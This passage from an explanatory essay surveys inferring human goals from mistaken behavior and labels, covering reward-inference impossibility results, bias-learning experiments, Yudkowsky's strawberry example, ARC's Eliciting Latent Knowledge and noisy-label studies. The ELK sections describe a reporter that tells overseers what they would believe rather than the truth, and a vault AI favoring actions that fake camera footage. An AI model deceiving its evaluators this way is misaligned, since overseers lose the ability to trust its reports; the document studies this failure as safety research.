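This holds for every compatible pair, including the shortest. If Dana's policy takes a million bits to describe and the two additions together take 100 bits, no compatible pair can be more than 100 bits shorter than the indifferent one. The same argument covers the other two degenerate pairs, with slightly different additions. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair is simpler still because it adds only two minus signs, or 12 bits in a language with six bits per symbol.

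The argument assumes that the language can express these additions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if converting any pair into one of the degenerate ones, or reversing its signs, never adds more than *c* bits. Ordinary programming languages should be *c*-reasonable for a small *c*, because the conversions involve only applying a function, searching for a maximum and changing a sign. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" produces the correct description of Dana and every other pair is extremely long, but only if they already knew the correct description.

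Other measures of simplicity don't help much. If we count running time as well as length, the indifferent pair still does as well as before, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's still allows a planner that simply picks the action with the highest reward. We could require the reward and the planner to be equally complex, but then one degenerate pair could cover some situations and another could cover the rest.

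### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, but not that they are shorter than the correct pair. This matters because a small difference in length is enough to make one pair much more probable than another. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, as in MDL, a correct pair 12 bits shorter than its reversal would be 4,096 times as probable.

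But such a lead would be fragile, because a language with a built-in search for the minimum might favor the reversed pair. More data can't increase the lead either, since every compatible pair already fits perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a pair people would consider reasonable is much longer than the shortest, partly because human biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include the size of such effects. But Dana's policy already includes what she would pay after seeing any number, so the degenerate pairs have to reproduce these effects too. The effects make a reasonable pair much longer only if marking them as mistakes takes many extra bits.

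Their better argument is that people don't agree on which behavior is a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In an experiment on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the line between wants and mistakes depends on the judge's culture and on how someone presents the question, a full description has to include both.

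A defender of simplicity can reply that the correct pair might still be the shortest way to produce the policy. If Dana's brain contains a goal of winning and a faulty search for moves, the shortest program for her behavior may contain them too. The indifferent pair would then include that whole program, plus a few bits for ignoring the reward. The conjecture therefore depends on how brains work, which the proof can't settle.

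We could also construct degenerate theories in physics, such as one where the laws do nothing and the initial conditions list the whole history of the world. Physicists aren't troubled by them, partly because they can set up new initial conditions and check whether the same laws still hold. A psychologist can't choose what Dana wants, although asking her to play for a prize comes close.

Looking inside a person's head might also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a full house, and Bob has been betting confidently but probably has a weaker hand. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that she probably will. Her reward in one case is exactly the negative of her reward in the other. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she calls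 when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it. But we would have to know which quantity in the program represents that chance, and nobody has labeled the quantities in a brain.

### Why predicting people is not enough

Paul Christiano had already described the difficulty in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, we have unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought this problem was still wide open.

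A perfect model of Dana's play would give away her queen whenever she would. To play better on her behalf, an assistant needs to know which parts of her play to discard, and it could learn this from a model of her errors. Christiano argues that we can't get such a model by the usual method of rewarding accurate predictions, because accuracy doesn't distinguish the good part of a decision from the bad part. He also doubts that human decisions come from a rational agent with some noise added. He thinks the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimizing would be something like reproductive success, which wouldn't show us what people want.

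In narrow tasks, a crude model of error is often good enough. The standard one is *noisy rationality*, which assumes a person chooses each action with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If saving the queen is worth 3 units more than pushing the pawn, Dana pushes the pawn about 5 percent of the time, so one lost queen is easy to explain as an accident. Assuming noisy rationality fixes the planner in advance, which excludes the degenerate pairs.

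The same assumption fails if Dana regularly overlooks knights. Suppose that when a knight threatens her queen, she pushes the pawn nine times out of ten. The best-fitting values then rate pushing the pawn ln 9 (about 2.2) units higher than saving the queen, which implies that she prefers to lose queens to knights.

More realistic assumptions about planning make it possible to infer goals from some failed attempts. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues did this in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* by modeling people as planners who alternate between limited searching and acting. A bias, if known, can even make it easier to infer what someone wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from the choice. An optimist takes the risk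 and heads for the larger reward. But an observer who doesn't know the person is an optimist could draw the wrong conclusion.

### Learning the mistakes from tasks with known goals

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network to represent it. They simulated people moving around a 14 by 14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some saw only nearby rewards, some gave in to temptation on the way to a larger reward, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the simulated people also chose their moves with random noise.

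The researchers tried two ways around the impossibility result. In the first, the network trained on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. In the second, the network was given no rewards. It was first trained to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then learned the planner and the rewards together. To score each method, the researchers planned optimally for the inferred reward and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

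| Assumption about the planner | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row matches what the theorem would lead us to expect. For an optimal simulated person, the method that did not start from an optimal planner earned 2.6 percent of the possible reward but predicted 72.4 percent of moves on grids with new walls. Starting from an optimal planner raised the reward to 88.5 percent and lowered the accuracy to 63.6 percent. Selecting a method by its prediction accuracy would therefore have picked the one that was worst at inferring what the person wanted.

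Learning biases reduced performance because the neural planner was inexact. For the same optimal person, an exact planner earned 98.1 percent, while the method that used known rewards earned 86.9 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. They had no human subjects, and their methods assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, whereas real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

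Known rewards give the learner information that simplicity can't, because they fix the reward and leave only the planner to work out. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the idea by training a model to infer rewards directly from behavior, using tasks where someone knows or can label the reward. The planner can then be learned, but knowledge of the rewards has to come from somewhere else. The rules of chess give 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but a father playing his young daughter may give away his queen on purpose. We rely on what we already believe about people when we decide that a tournament player wants to win.

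### When the model of error is wrong

Even with the right model of how people choose, their behavior does not fully determine their reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes exactly which rewards we cannot tell apart when behavior is noisily rational. If we add a bonus for being in each situation and subtract the expected, discounted bonus of the next situation, the person's behavior stays the same, so we cannot detect the change however much data we collect. This is mostly harmless while actions keep the same consequences, but if the consequences change, optimizing the altered reward can lead to different behavior.

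A wrong model is more dangerous, and a good fit doesn't rule it out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that for any policy that gives every available action some chance, there is a reward that makes noisy rationality fit it. If the person isn't noisily rational, the calculation still produces a definite reward, but it may not be the person's own. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For example, a traveler who has never heard of a bus route might appear to dislike it.

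Small errors in the model are less serious. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if some reward close to the true one explains an expert's behavior, the learned reward carries over to new settings about as well as the expert does. This covers an expert who is somewhat more or less noisy than the model assumes, and the resulting loss grows with the square of that difference. But the result doesn't guarantee an assistant that could outperform the person, which is what Christiano wanted.

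Making the model of behavior less strict involves a trade-off, which *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes for a driver whose goal is to drive safely. Assuming that the driver is optimal leaves fewer possible rewards than assuming only that the driver is fairly good, so the error we can calculate is smaller. But if the driver isn't optimal, the stricter assumption adds an error of unknown size.

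Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved that an observer who sees only a user's choices may be unable to detect the user's bias. The user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown probabilities of success. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but the user mistakes one failure in five for a success. The user then perceives success 60 percent of the time and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 60 percent of the time. An observer who starts with even odds on whether the user is biased will still have even odds after a million choices.

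Biechy and colleagues also found a bias that an observer can detect by intervening. A user with confirmation bias discounts failures that contradict a confident belief. If the observer makes a favored option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up, while the biased user keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many failures are enough, given the two models of the user and their shared starting beliefs. The test can be useless against biases that don't depend on beliefs, and nobody has determined whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias. The observer also has to know that the forced outcomes are failures, the same kind of outside knowledge that Shah and colleagues supplied with known rewards.

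An explicit model of what people believe can sometimes remove the ambiguity. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a person who evaluates an AI system after seeing only part of what it did. If we know how the person fills in the rest, we can ask which values would produce their evaluations. The paper calls a belief model *complete* if all the values that fit the evaluations agree about what the system did. It later relaxes the requirement to know the belief model exactly, but the learner still needs some information about the person's beliefs that the evaluations don't provide.

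### Feedback that later evidence can overturn

After losing her queen, Dana might say, "I meant to do that." A learner that always trusts such remarks would conclude that she wanted to lose it. A more careful learner would record the remark and reinterpret it if she later admitted she had been embarrassed.

Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* asks for learners that can do this with every kind of feedback. His main example is how children learn correct English from people who make mistakes, even though neither the speakers' usage, nor their approval, nor any list of rules defines it perfectly. Demski proposes a system that learns how to interpret feedback and also accepts feedback on how it interprets. Any of these levels could be mistaken, so he wants lessons from one level to carry over to the others.

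In a review, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman object that language has no single correct usage. Journalists and novelists follow different norms, so a system could surpass people at many kinds of writing without approaching one ideal. The objection weakens the example, but a learner still has to recognize mistakes within each kind of writing.

The review's other, more relevant objection is that learning a map from what people say to what they mean seems to restate the original problem. A system that judges its own way of learning also depends heavily on where it starts, so two such systems could examine themselves carefully and reach different conclusions. Unlike a fixed preference for simplicity, Demski's proposal lets a learner recover from bad assumptions about feedback. Much of what it adds can be learned, but the learner needs some initial idea of when one piece of feedback should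 override another. Demski's own attempt to build such a system didn't achieve fully reinterpretable feedback.

### Labels as attempts to communicate

Another suggestion is to treat a label as a message. The learner then looks for a rule that fits the examples and also explains why someone who wanted to convey that rule would have chosen them.

Suppose a teacher shows a learner one sum, 23 + 14 = 37, which fits both ordinary addition and addition without carrying. If she picked the problem at random, the example doesn't favor either rule, because 55 percent of problems have no carry whichever rule she means. But suppose she picked it expecting the learner to assume ordinary addition. To teach the unusual rule, she would probably pick a problem with a carry, where the two rules give different answers, say nine times in ten. To teach ordinary addition, she would have no reason to avoid problems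 without a carry, and might pick one 55 percent of the time. Her choice of 23 + 14 then favors ordinary addition by 55 to 10.

This approach uses the teacher's purpose as evidence, in addition to simplicity. It suits labels and lessons better than chess moves, because Dana wasn't trying to communicate anything when she lost her queen. The learner also needs a model of what the teacher expects it to conclude, and that model can be wrong. The learner could improve the model by practicing on messages whose meaning it already knows, but it needs some initial model to start from.

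People can also be mistaken about the subject while communicating sincerely. When Tom writes 62 for 45 + 27, he is sincerely trying to tell his teacher the sum.

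## A thought experiment about a machine that predicts its labelers

Tom's answer of 62 depends on the numbers in the problem and on his habit of leaving out the carry. Most labels likewise depend on both the case and the person labeling it. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described what this means for an AI system that learns a concept from labels.

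In his example, one person puts objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam. Another person watches and presses a button whenever there seems to be a strawberry there, to teach the system what a strawberry is. But each press is the last step in a chain of causes. A strawberry grows on a farm, someone puts it on the pedestal, and the watcher sees it, takes it for a strawberry and presses the button. The presses fit several concepts along this chain, including *thing from a strawberry farm*, *strawberry*, *thing that the watcher takes for a strawberry* and *anything that gets the button pressed*.

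Concepts causally closer to the button press fit the labels better, provided that the system understands people well enough to use them. If a plastic strawberry fools the watcher, *thing that the watcher takes for a strawberry* predicts the label correctly, while *strawberry* doesn't. Yudkowsky also imagines the watcher slipping on a banana peel and hitting the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. He says the system would have to take banana peels into account to achieve maximum accuracy. MDL wouldn't add a rule about banana peels for a single accident, because listing the scarf as an exception takes fewer bits. Plastic strawberries are a more serious problem because they could fool the watcher every time.

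Experiments wouldn't correct the system's concept. If it put a plastic strawberry on the pedestal to find out whether plastic ones count, the watcher would press the button. Forbidding references to the watcher might not help either, since a sufficiently complicated description of shapes and colors could cover exactly the objects that would fool her. The problem might also appear late, because a system that can model strawberries but not people would do best with the intended concept, and could abandon it after learning more about the watcher. Yudkowsky didn't consider the problem hopeless. He suggested, for instance, that designers might stop the strawberry concept from becoming more complex once it worked well enough.

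Yudkowsky extended the point to human feedback in general in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be dangerous, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best explanation of their answers also predicts their errors. This agrees with the calculation for Tom, in which a short pattern of mistakes eventually became part of the shortest description. How soon that happens depends on how compactly real raters' errors can be described, which Yudkowsky does not estimate.

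### The vault and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, developed the problem into a detailed thought experiment. A diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and defenses that are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a *predictor*, which uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

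Some actions would produce good footage even though the diamond was gone, by replacing it with a fake or making the camera show a false picture. People watching couldn't tell. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering in its internal computations.

The designers train a *reporter* to extract that information. This component reads the predictor's computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the training answers, but only for scenes simple enough to judge confidently. For example, a weak AI might operate the vault, so any tampering would be obvious. The designers hope that the reporter will keep giving correct answers about scenes that people can't judge.

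Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. They assume that the predictor and the labelers each make inferences with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the labelers'. Suppose the labelers think of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor has a variable for each point in space that records what is there. The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports which of the three places that point is in.

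The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| Scene | Human labeler | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and the camera shows a false picture | Yes | No | Yes |

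The answers are about whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. In the terms used for Tom, the direct translator has learned the intended concept and the human simulator has learned the labeling process.

### Perfect labels and imperfect ones

If the labelers never make a mistake in training, the data contain only scenes like those in the first two rows of the table. Both reporters match every label, so L(D | H) is zero for both, and fit can't decide between them. The outcome depends on what else the training method favors, such as short descriptions or fast computation. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. (Gradient descent is the standard method of training neural networks, which repeatedly makes small adjustments that reduce the error.)

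Suppose a scene like the one in the third row is labeled "yes" in the training data. The human simulator matches that label and the direct translator doesn't. Christiano and colleagues conclude that if the labelers ever make a mistake, the learning process would select the simulator. That is true if only fit matters. If simplicity matters too, the process can still select the translator despite a few mistakes, provided that the translator's description is shorter than the simulator's.

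For example, suppose the translator is 1,000 bits shorter, the questions are all yes-or-no, and the simulator reproduces every mistake. With a million labels, listing 65 exceptions takes slightly less than 1,000 bits and listing 66 takes slightly more, so MDL selects the translator if the labelers make at most 65 mistakes. With a billion labels, specifying where each mistake is takes more bits, so 39 mistakes are enough to favor the simulator. The tolerable error rate falls from about 1 in 15,000 to about 1 in 26 million. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of allowance a "margin of error". They expect any training method that favors the translator when labels are perfect to have some margin, but they can't say how large. If the simulator is shorter than the translator, there is no margin.

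### Keeping mistakes out of the training data

Yudkowsky emphasizes labelers' mistakes, while Christiano and colleagues mostly set them aside. They think the tie between the reporters is probably the more fundamental obstacle, because training could produce a human simulator even with perfect labels. They also describe, in an appendix, several ways to deal with imperfect labels that they consider promising.

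The designers would begin by penalizing fewer answers. If the reporter has to predict exactly what labelers say, any arbitrary habit in their answers favors the simulator. Instead, the designers could generate an alternative to each answer and penalize the original only if a person judged it clearly worse. An honest answer would then incur a penalty only when a labeler was confidently wrong. This makes labelers' quirks harmless, but not their confident errors, such as Tom's belief that 45 + 27 is 62.

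To deal with confident mistakes, another AI system could act as a critic and point out how a labeler might be wrong. The labeler could then decline to answer, which does no harm as long as enough confident labels remain. Christiano and colleagues mention that these labels might have to meet an error rate of one in a billion, and say this level of confidence "does not seem extraordinary". I think that is a very demanding standard, even for a question as easy as whether a diamond is in a room. A sufficiently capable critic might also be able to make people doubt anything, so the proposal relies on other safety methods to keep the critic honest.

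The designers could also reduce the number of labels they need. If the reporter can learn from 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 will probably mean that none of them are mislabeled. But Christiano and colleagues worry most about cases where the translator is complicated, and learning a complicated reporter may take many examples. Some ways of learning faster could also favor the simulator.

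Researchers could also recheck the most influential labels. If a few wrong labels produce a simulator, they should have an unusually large effect on how the reporter answers questions about confusing scenes. Researchers could measure that effect to find the labels, then either discard them or examine those scenes more carefully. This might work for a few plastic strawberries among a million real ones, but it wouldn't work for the 450 dropped carries in a thousand of Tom's sums, because no small group of labels is responsible for the pattern, and Tom would give the same answers again.

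### Which reporter has the shorter description?

With perfect labels, the human simulator and the direct translator fit equally well, but a preference for simplicity could favor the translator. A description of the simulator has to include everything the labelers understand about diamonds, thieves and cameras, and how they draw conclusions from footage. The translator only has to find each human concept in the predictor's computations, because the predictor has already worked out what happened. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing the reporter's complexity. They also considered training a reporter to answer a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator for that question would have to find only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need a model of how people interpret footage.

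They tested ideas like this by looking for a counterexample and rejected any idea that failed in even one plausible case. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would usually fail.

The counterexample to the complexity penalty is a very large predictor. The simulator's length depends on the people it simulates, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, while the translator can get longer. To count the people in a room, the translator might have to work from rigid bodies, molecules, atoms or fields, and each further layer can add to its length. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that physics has a limited number of these layers, but they think other differences between human and machine concepts could have the same effect.

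They give a more precise example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbors are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and all other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor tracks individual cells. People see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. The simulator must include the rules for how these objects behave, and "moves diagonally" is as short for a large object as for a small one. The translator must include the exact arrangement of cells that makes up each object. An arrangement of 10,000 cells can take up to 10,000 bits to describe, so if the objects are large enough, the translator can have the longer description. The arrangements must be irregular, because a repetitive one would also have a short description.

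Christiano has hoped that the predictor's complexity limits the translator's. Suppose the predictor counts as knowing something only if it uses that information to predict better. The translator might then never need to be longer than the part of the predictor that uses the information, plus an amount that depends on human concepts. If so, learning the translator might not be much harder than learning the predictor. But the translator could still be longer than the simulator, because the limit rises with the size of the predictor and the simulator's length does not.

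The simulator may be able to reuse the predictor's model of people instead of containing its own description of them. A predictor that can forecast footage of people already has a model of how they behave, so the simulator would need only instructions for finding that model and applying it to the footage. Christiano and colleagues think this reuse is almost inevitable if the designers train the predictor and reporter together. They concentrate on simulators that describe people from scratch, because those would still be possible even if the designers prevented reuse.

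Another of their ideas is, in effect, to count the bits for the predictor and reporter together. Suppose the simulator takes 10,000 bits, the translator 50,000 and the predictor a million. The translator shows how human concepts correspond to the predictor's variables, so anyone who has it and understands people can describe the predictor in fewer bits. If this saves more than 40,000 bits, the predictor and translator together take fewer bits than the predictor and simulator.

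But the saving can't exceed the length of the predictor, and a predictor can be short even if it does an enormous amount of computation. A model of physics, for instance, might apply the same few laws to every atom. If the predictor took only 30,000 bits, the predictor and simulator together would take 40,000, which is less than the translator alone. A real predictor would also have to describe the starting arrangement of the atoms, including those that make up people, which would take many more bits. Christiano and colleagues doubt that these extra bits would change the result, because the simulator helps to describe people just as well as the translator does, but they don't consider the question settled.

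### Penalties on computation

The human simulator has to reason like a person to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing the reporter's computation time. A large predictor is a problem for this penalty too. If it has ten trillion variables, looking up an answer might mean checking a large share of them, while the simulator's work stays about the same as long as human reasoning about the footage is fairly easy to reproduce.

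The penalty would favor the translator only if the training questions were hard to answer from the footage but easy to answer from the predictor's computations. A question about an encrypted message in the footage probably wouldn't qualify. The simulator couldn't realistically work out what the message said, but the predictor probably couldn't either, so the translator would have no answer to look up. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a suitable set of questions exists, and they found this approach much more hopeful than penalizing complexity.

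They also considered favoring reporters that rely on results the predictor computes early. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that a thief takes the diamond, while the simulator needs the rest of the footage, which might contain a clue that people would notice. But people's beliefs can be settled before the facts are. Suppose a thief makes the camera show a false picture and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. A reporter could answer earlier by saying "safe" as soon as the predictor has computed that people would see nothing wrong.

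Comparing a reporter's answers across many scenes could also reveal a simulator. Suppose the diamond looks safe in half of the scenes where a certain harmless-looking action occurs. In 49 percent of the scenes, it looks safe because someone has tampered with the camera, and in 1 percent because the vault has stopped the thief. The predictor accounts for this, but people don't know the action is related to tampering and consider the two explanations equally likely. The simulator therefore reports tampering in 25 percent of the scenes and a successful defense in 25 percent. It reports both in only 0.5 percent, compared with about 6 percent if they were independent, because either one is enough to explain the footage. The translator's answers would not show this pattern. People could notice it without understanding the action, and training could penalize it.

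The counterexample is a reporter that also works out which patterns people would find suspicious and adjusts its answers to avoid them. Christiano and colleagues thought such a reporter probably exists, but were much less sure that it would need less computation than the translator.

### What the prize entries added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited other people to propose solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"). A proposal could win by overcoming all the counterexamples published so far. The organizers then described new cases in which the winning ideas could fail.

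Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer were among those who proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter reads it, keeping enough information to answer people's questions but not enough to reconstruct the footage. Without the footage, it would be harder for a reporter to predict what people would believe. But the best possible compression might consist of the human simulator's answers, written in an efficient code. It would contain only the information needed to reproduce the labels, including the labelers' mistakes. Computing that code exactly could require going through every possible state of the world, so it may not be feasible. The Alignment Research Center expected a real compressor to translate directly in some places and do something more like imitating people in others.

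Sam Marks proposed penalizing sudden changes in the reporter's answers. For example, a thief might commit a series of robberies, each time putting a screen with a false picture in front of the camera twice as fast as before. At some point the screen goes up between two frames and people no longer notice it. The simulator's answer then switches from "stolen" to "safe", although hardly anything has changed in the room. But it is hard to measure how much has changed. If the predictor represents the world as a list of sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the list but can describe a very different world, in which case the direct translator's answer should switch.

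Several entrants suggested starting with a simple predictor, for which the translator might be the shortest reporter. The designers would then make the predictor more powerful in small steps, favoring the smallest change to the reporter at each step. Updating a translator slightly should take fewer bits than replacing it with a simulator. This could fail if the predictor acquires a completely new way of making predictions, even one it hardly uses at first. The translator would need a new part to handle it, and adding a simulator for that part alone might take fewer bits.

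### Reporters that do not imitate anyone

One strategy that Christiano and colleagues considered shows that the problem is broader than imitation of people, despite the name "human simulator". They imagined asking a trusted person to tamper with the camera during training and then label the scene. This person knows about the tampering, so the label can be correct even if it would surprise anyone who saw only the footage. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get such labels wrong.

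But a reporter could use human concepts and reason from the footage much better than any viewer. It would check for every kind of tampering a person could think of, and would match the operator's labels without imitating anyone's actual judgment. It would still fail if the vault's AI system found a method that depended on physics nobody understands. Giving the labelers AI assistants to improve their understanding would raise the standard the reporter has to meet in training, but the same problem would return wherever the predictor's understanding exceeded the best that people and their assistants could achieve.

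*ELK Proposal* tries to make honest translation useful for prediction. Partway through its work, the predictor has to pass the problem to a fixed model of a human mind, which continues the reasoning and passes the result back. The author hoped that the predictor would get the most useful work out of this model by giving it an accurate account of the situation in human terms.

Evan Hubinger found a counterexample that doesn't involve predicting what people believe. The predictor could work out what several imaginary extra cameras would show and give those pictures to the model of the human mind. In training, the pictures would be accurate and useful. Later, someone could tamper with things in a way that would have fooled the imaginary cameras too. The reporter would then say the diamond was safe even though the predictor's computations showed that it wasn't. After this, the author considered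 it 90 percent likely that no simple design is free of counterexamples.

In all of these cases, the reporter reasons separately to reach its answers instead of reading off the predictor's conclusion. Better labels can eliminate reporters that reason badly about the training scenes. A reporter that reasons well enough to match every training label is harder to eliminate, because the labels contain no evidence against it.

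### More recent arguments

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) turned the argument about mistakes into a theorem. It considers an agent that answers questions and an evaluator that scores the answers. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent (roughly, one that keeps scoring well when conditions change) is an "evaluation simulator", which answers in whatever way the evaluator will score highly. The evaluator could be a person or an automated test of computer code that always misses the same kind of bug.

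The word "learnable" excludes random slips like Ida's. Another theorem in the paper covers evaluators that make no mistakes during training. If they would make mistakes in any other conditions, there is always a risk that the agent will turn out to be an evaluation simulator. This is the tie between the two reporters again, and the result is weaker than the other theorem's because it establishes a risk rather than a certainty. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50 percent.

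With stronger assumptions, simple scenes can be enough to determine the right answers everywhere. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* assumes that a linear map, which only multiplies quantities by fixed weights and adds them up, can convert an AI system's concepts into a person's. Suppose a person's evaluation is a weighted sum of two features, and the learner doesn't know the weights. The person's evaluation of a scene with feature strengths of 1 and 0 gives the first weight, and their evaluation of a scene with strengths of 1 and 1 then gives the second. A thousand more scenes with strengths of 1 and 0 wouldn't help the learner find the second weight. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the scenes that the person understands correctly are varied enough.

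The assumption excludes the human simulator because the simulator isn't a linear function of these features. Christiano and colleagues allowed the translation to be arbitrarily complicated, so no variety of simple scenes was enough for them. We need experiments to find out how complicated the translation is for actual AI systems.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) calls the gap between what models represent and what they report "empirical rather than purely theoretical", and proposes a training method to reduce it. The designers train a language model on evaluations of varying quality and tell it the quality of each one. When they use the model, they ask for answers that an ideal evaluator would approve.

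Some prize entrants had suggested something similar, with a series of increasingly careful judges. The Alignment Research Center objected that a reporter might learn to predict a judge more careful than any in the training data but still fallible. Telling the reporter which judge produced each label could prevent that, because the reporter would also have to match the less careful judges' mistakes. But the simplest way to match all the training labels may be to model how each one came about, and none of them came from an ideal judge.

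## Experiments with mislabeled images and with games by weak players

Christiano and colleagues could only reason about which reporter would result from training, and the theorems on random noise apply to learners that return the shortest program or the smallest network. Real networks are trained by gradient descent, which does not involve computing description length, so we need experiments to find out what they do with labelers' mistakes.

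### Memorizing random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether ordinary networks could fit labels that follow no pattern. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes such as ship and frog, and replaced every training label with a random one. Listing the 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits, and almost certainly no rule could shorten the list by much.

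The networks fitted the random labels. A small version of the Inception network matched every training label but classified only 9.8 percent of new images correctly, no better than guessing. Trained on the true labels, it classified 86 percent of new images correctly. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, didn't stop it from memorizing the random labels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and their accuracy on new images fell gradually as the share of random labels rose.

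Memorizing labels doesn't determine what a network will do with a new case. According to *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that perfectly memorize the same random labels still differ substantially on images they haven't seen. Similarly, the bare list of the pupil's answers gave no answer for 45 + 27.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks learn regular patterns before they memorize exceptions. They gave between 20 and 80 percent of the training images random labels and tracked accuracy during training. Accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted its training labels, then fell as the network memorized the random ones. The network's rule also became more complicated at that stage, in that a tiny change to the pixels altered its answer for more of the images. Dropout, which switches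 off randomly chosen units during training, slowed the memorization without making the network worse at learning from real labels.

Stopping training at the peak therefore gives something like the rule without its list of exceptions. This would remove many of Ida's slips, but it is unlikely to fix Tom's dropped carry, which is a regular pattern that affects 45 percent of problems.

Researchers disagree about how closely this behavior matches a preference for short descriptions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small already favors algorithmic simplicity very strongly. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) finds that there is still a gap between description-length theory and practical training objectives. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) is more skeptical, because every predictor favors short descriptions in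 some code. Evidence that networks prefer simple functions by one measure doesn't establish that they share the preference built into Kolmogorov complexity. The experiments below are therefore evidence about networks and only indirect evidence about MDL.

### Mistakes that people make about small pictures

Random labels imitate human error poorly. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected real mistakes by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the CIFAR-10 training images. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so they are easy to misread. Three workers labeled each image independently, and each worker earned three cents per set of ten images. The resulting dataset is called CIFAR-10N.

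About 18 percent of the individual labels were wrong, judged against the official ones. A majority vote among the three workers, with ties broken at random, reduced this to 9 percent. For 40 percent of the images, at least one of the three workers gave a wrong label.

These figures imply that the workers tended to make the same mistakes. If they had erred independently, at their actual rates, and spread their wrong answers evenly over the other nine classes, a majority vote would have been wrong on about 6 percent of images instead of 9. All three workers would have agreed on the same wrong label for about three images out of 50,000. In fact, they agreed on 60.27 percent of the images and were all correct on 59.79 percent, so they gave the same wrong label to about 240 images.

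Workers mostly confused classes that look alike. They swapped trucks and automobiles about 25 to 30 percent of the time, and they mistook animals mainly for other animals. They also favored some labels over others, such as "automobile" over "truck" and "horse" over "deer".

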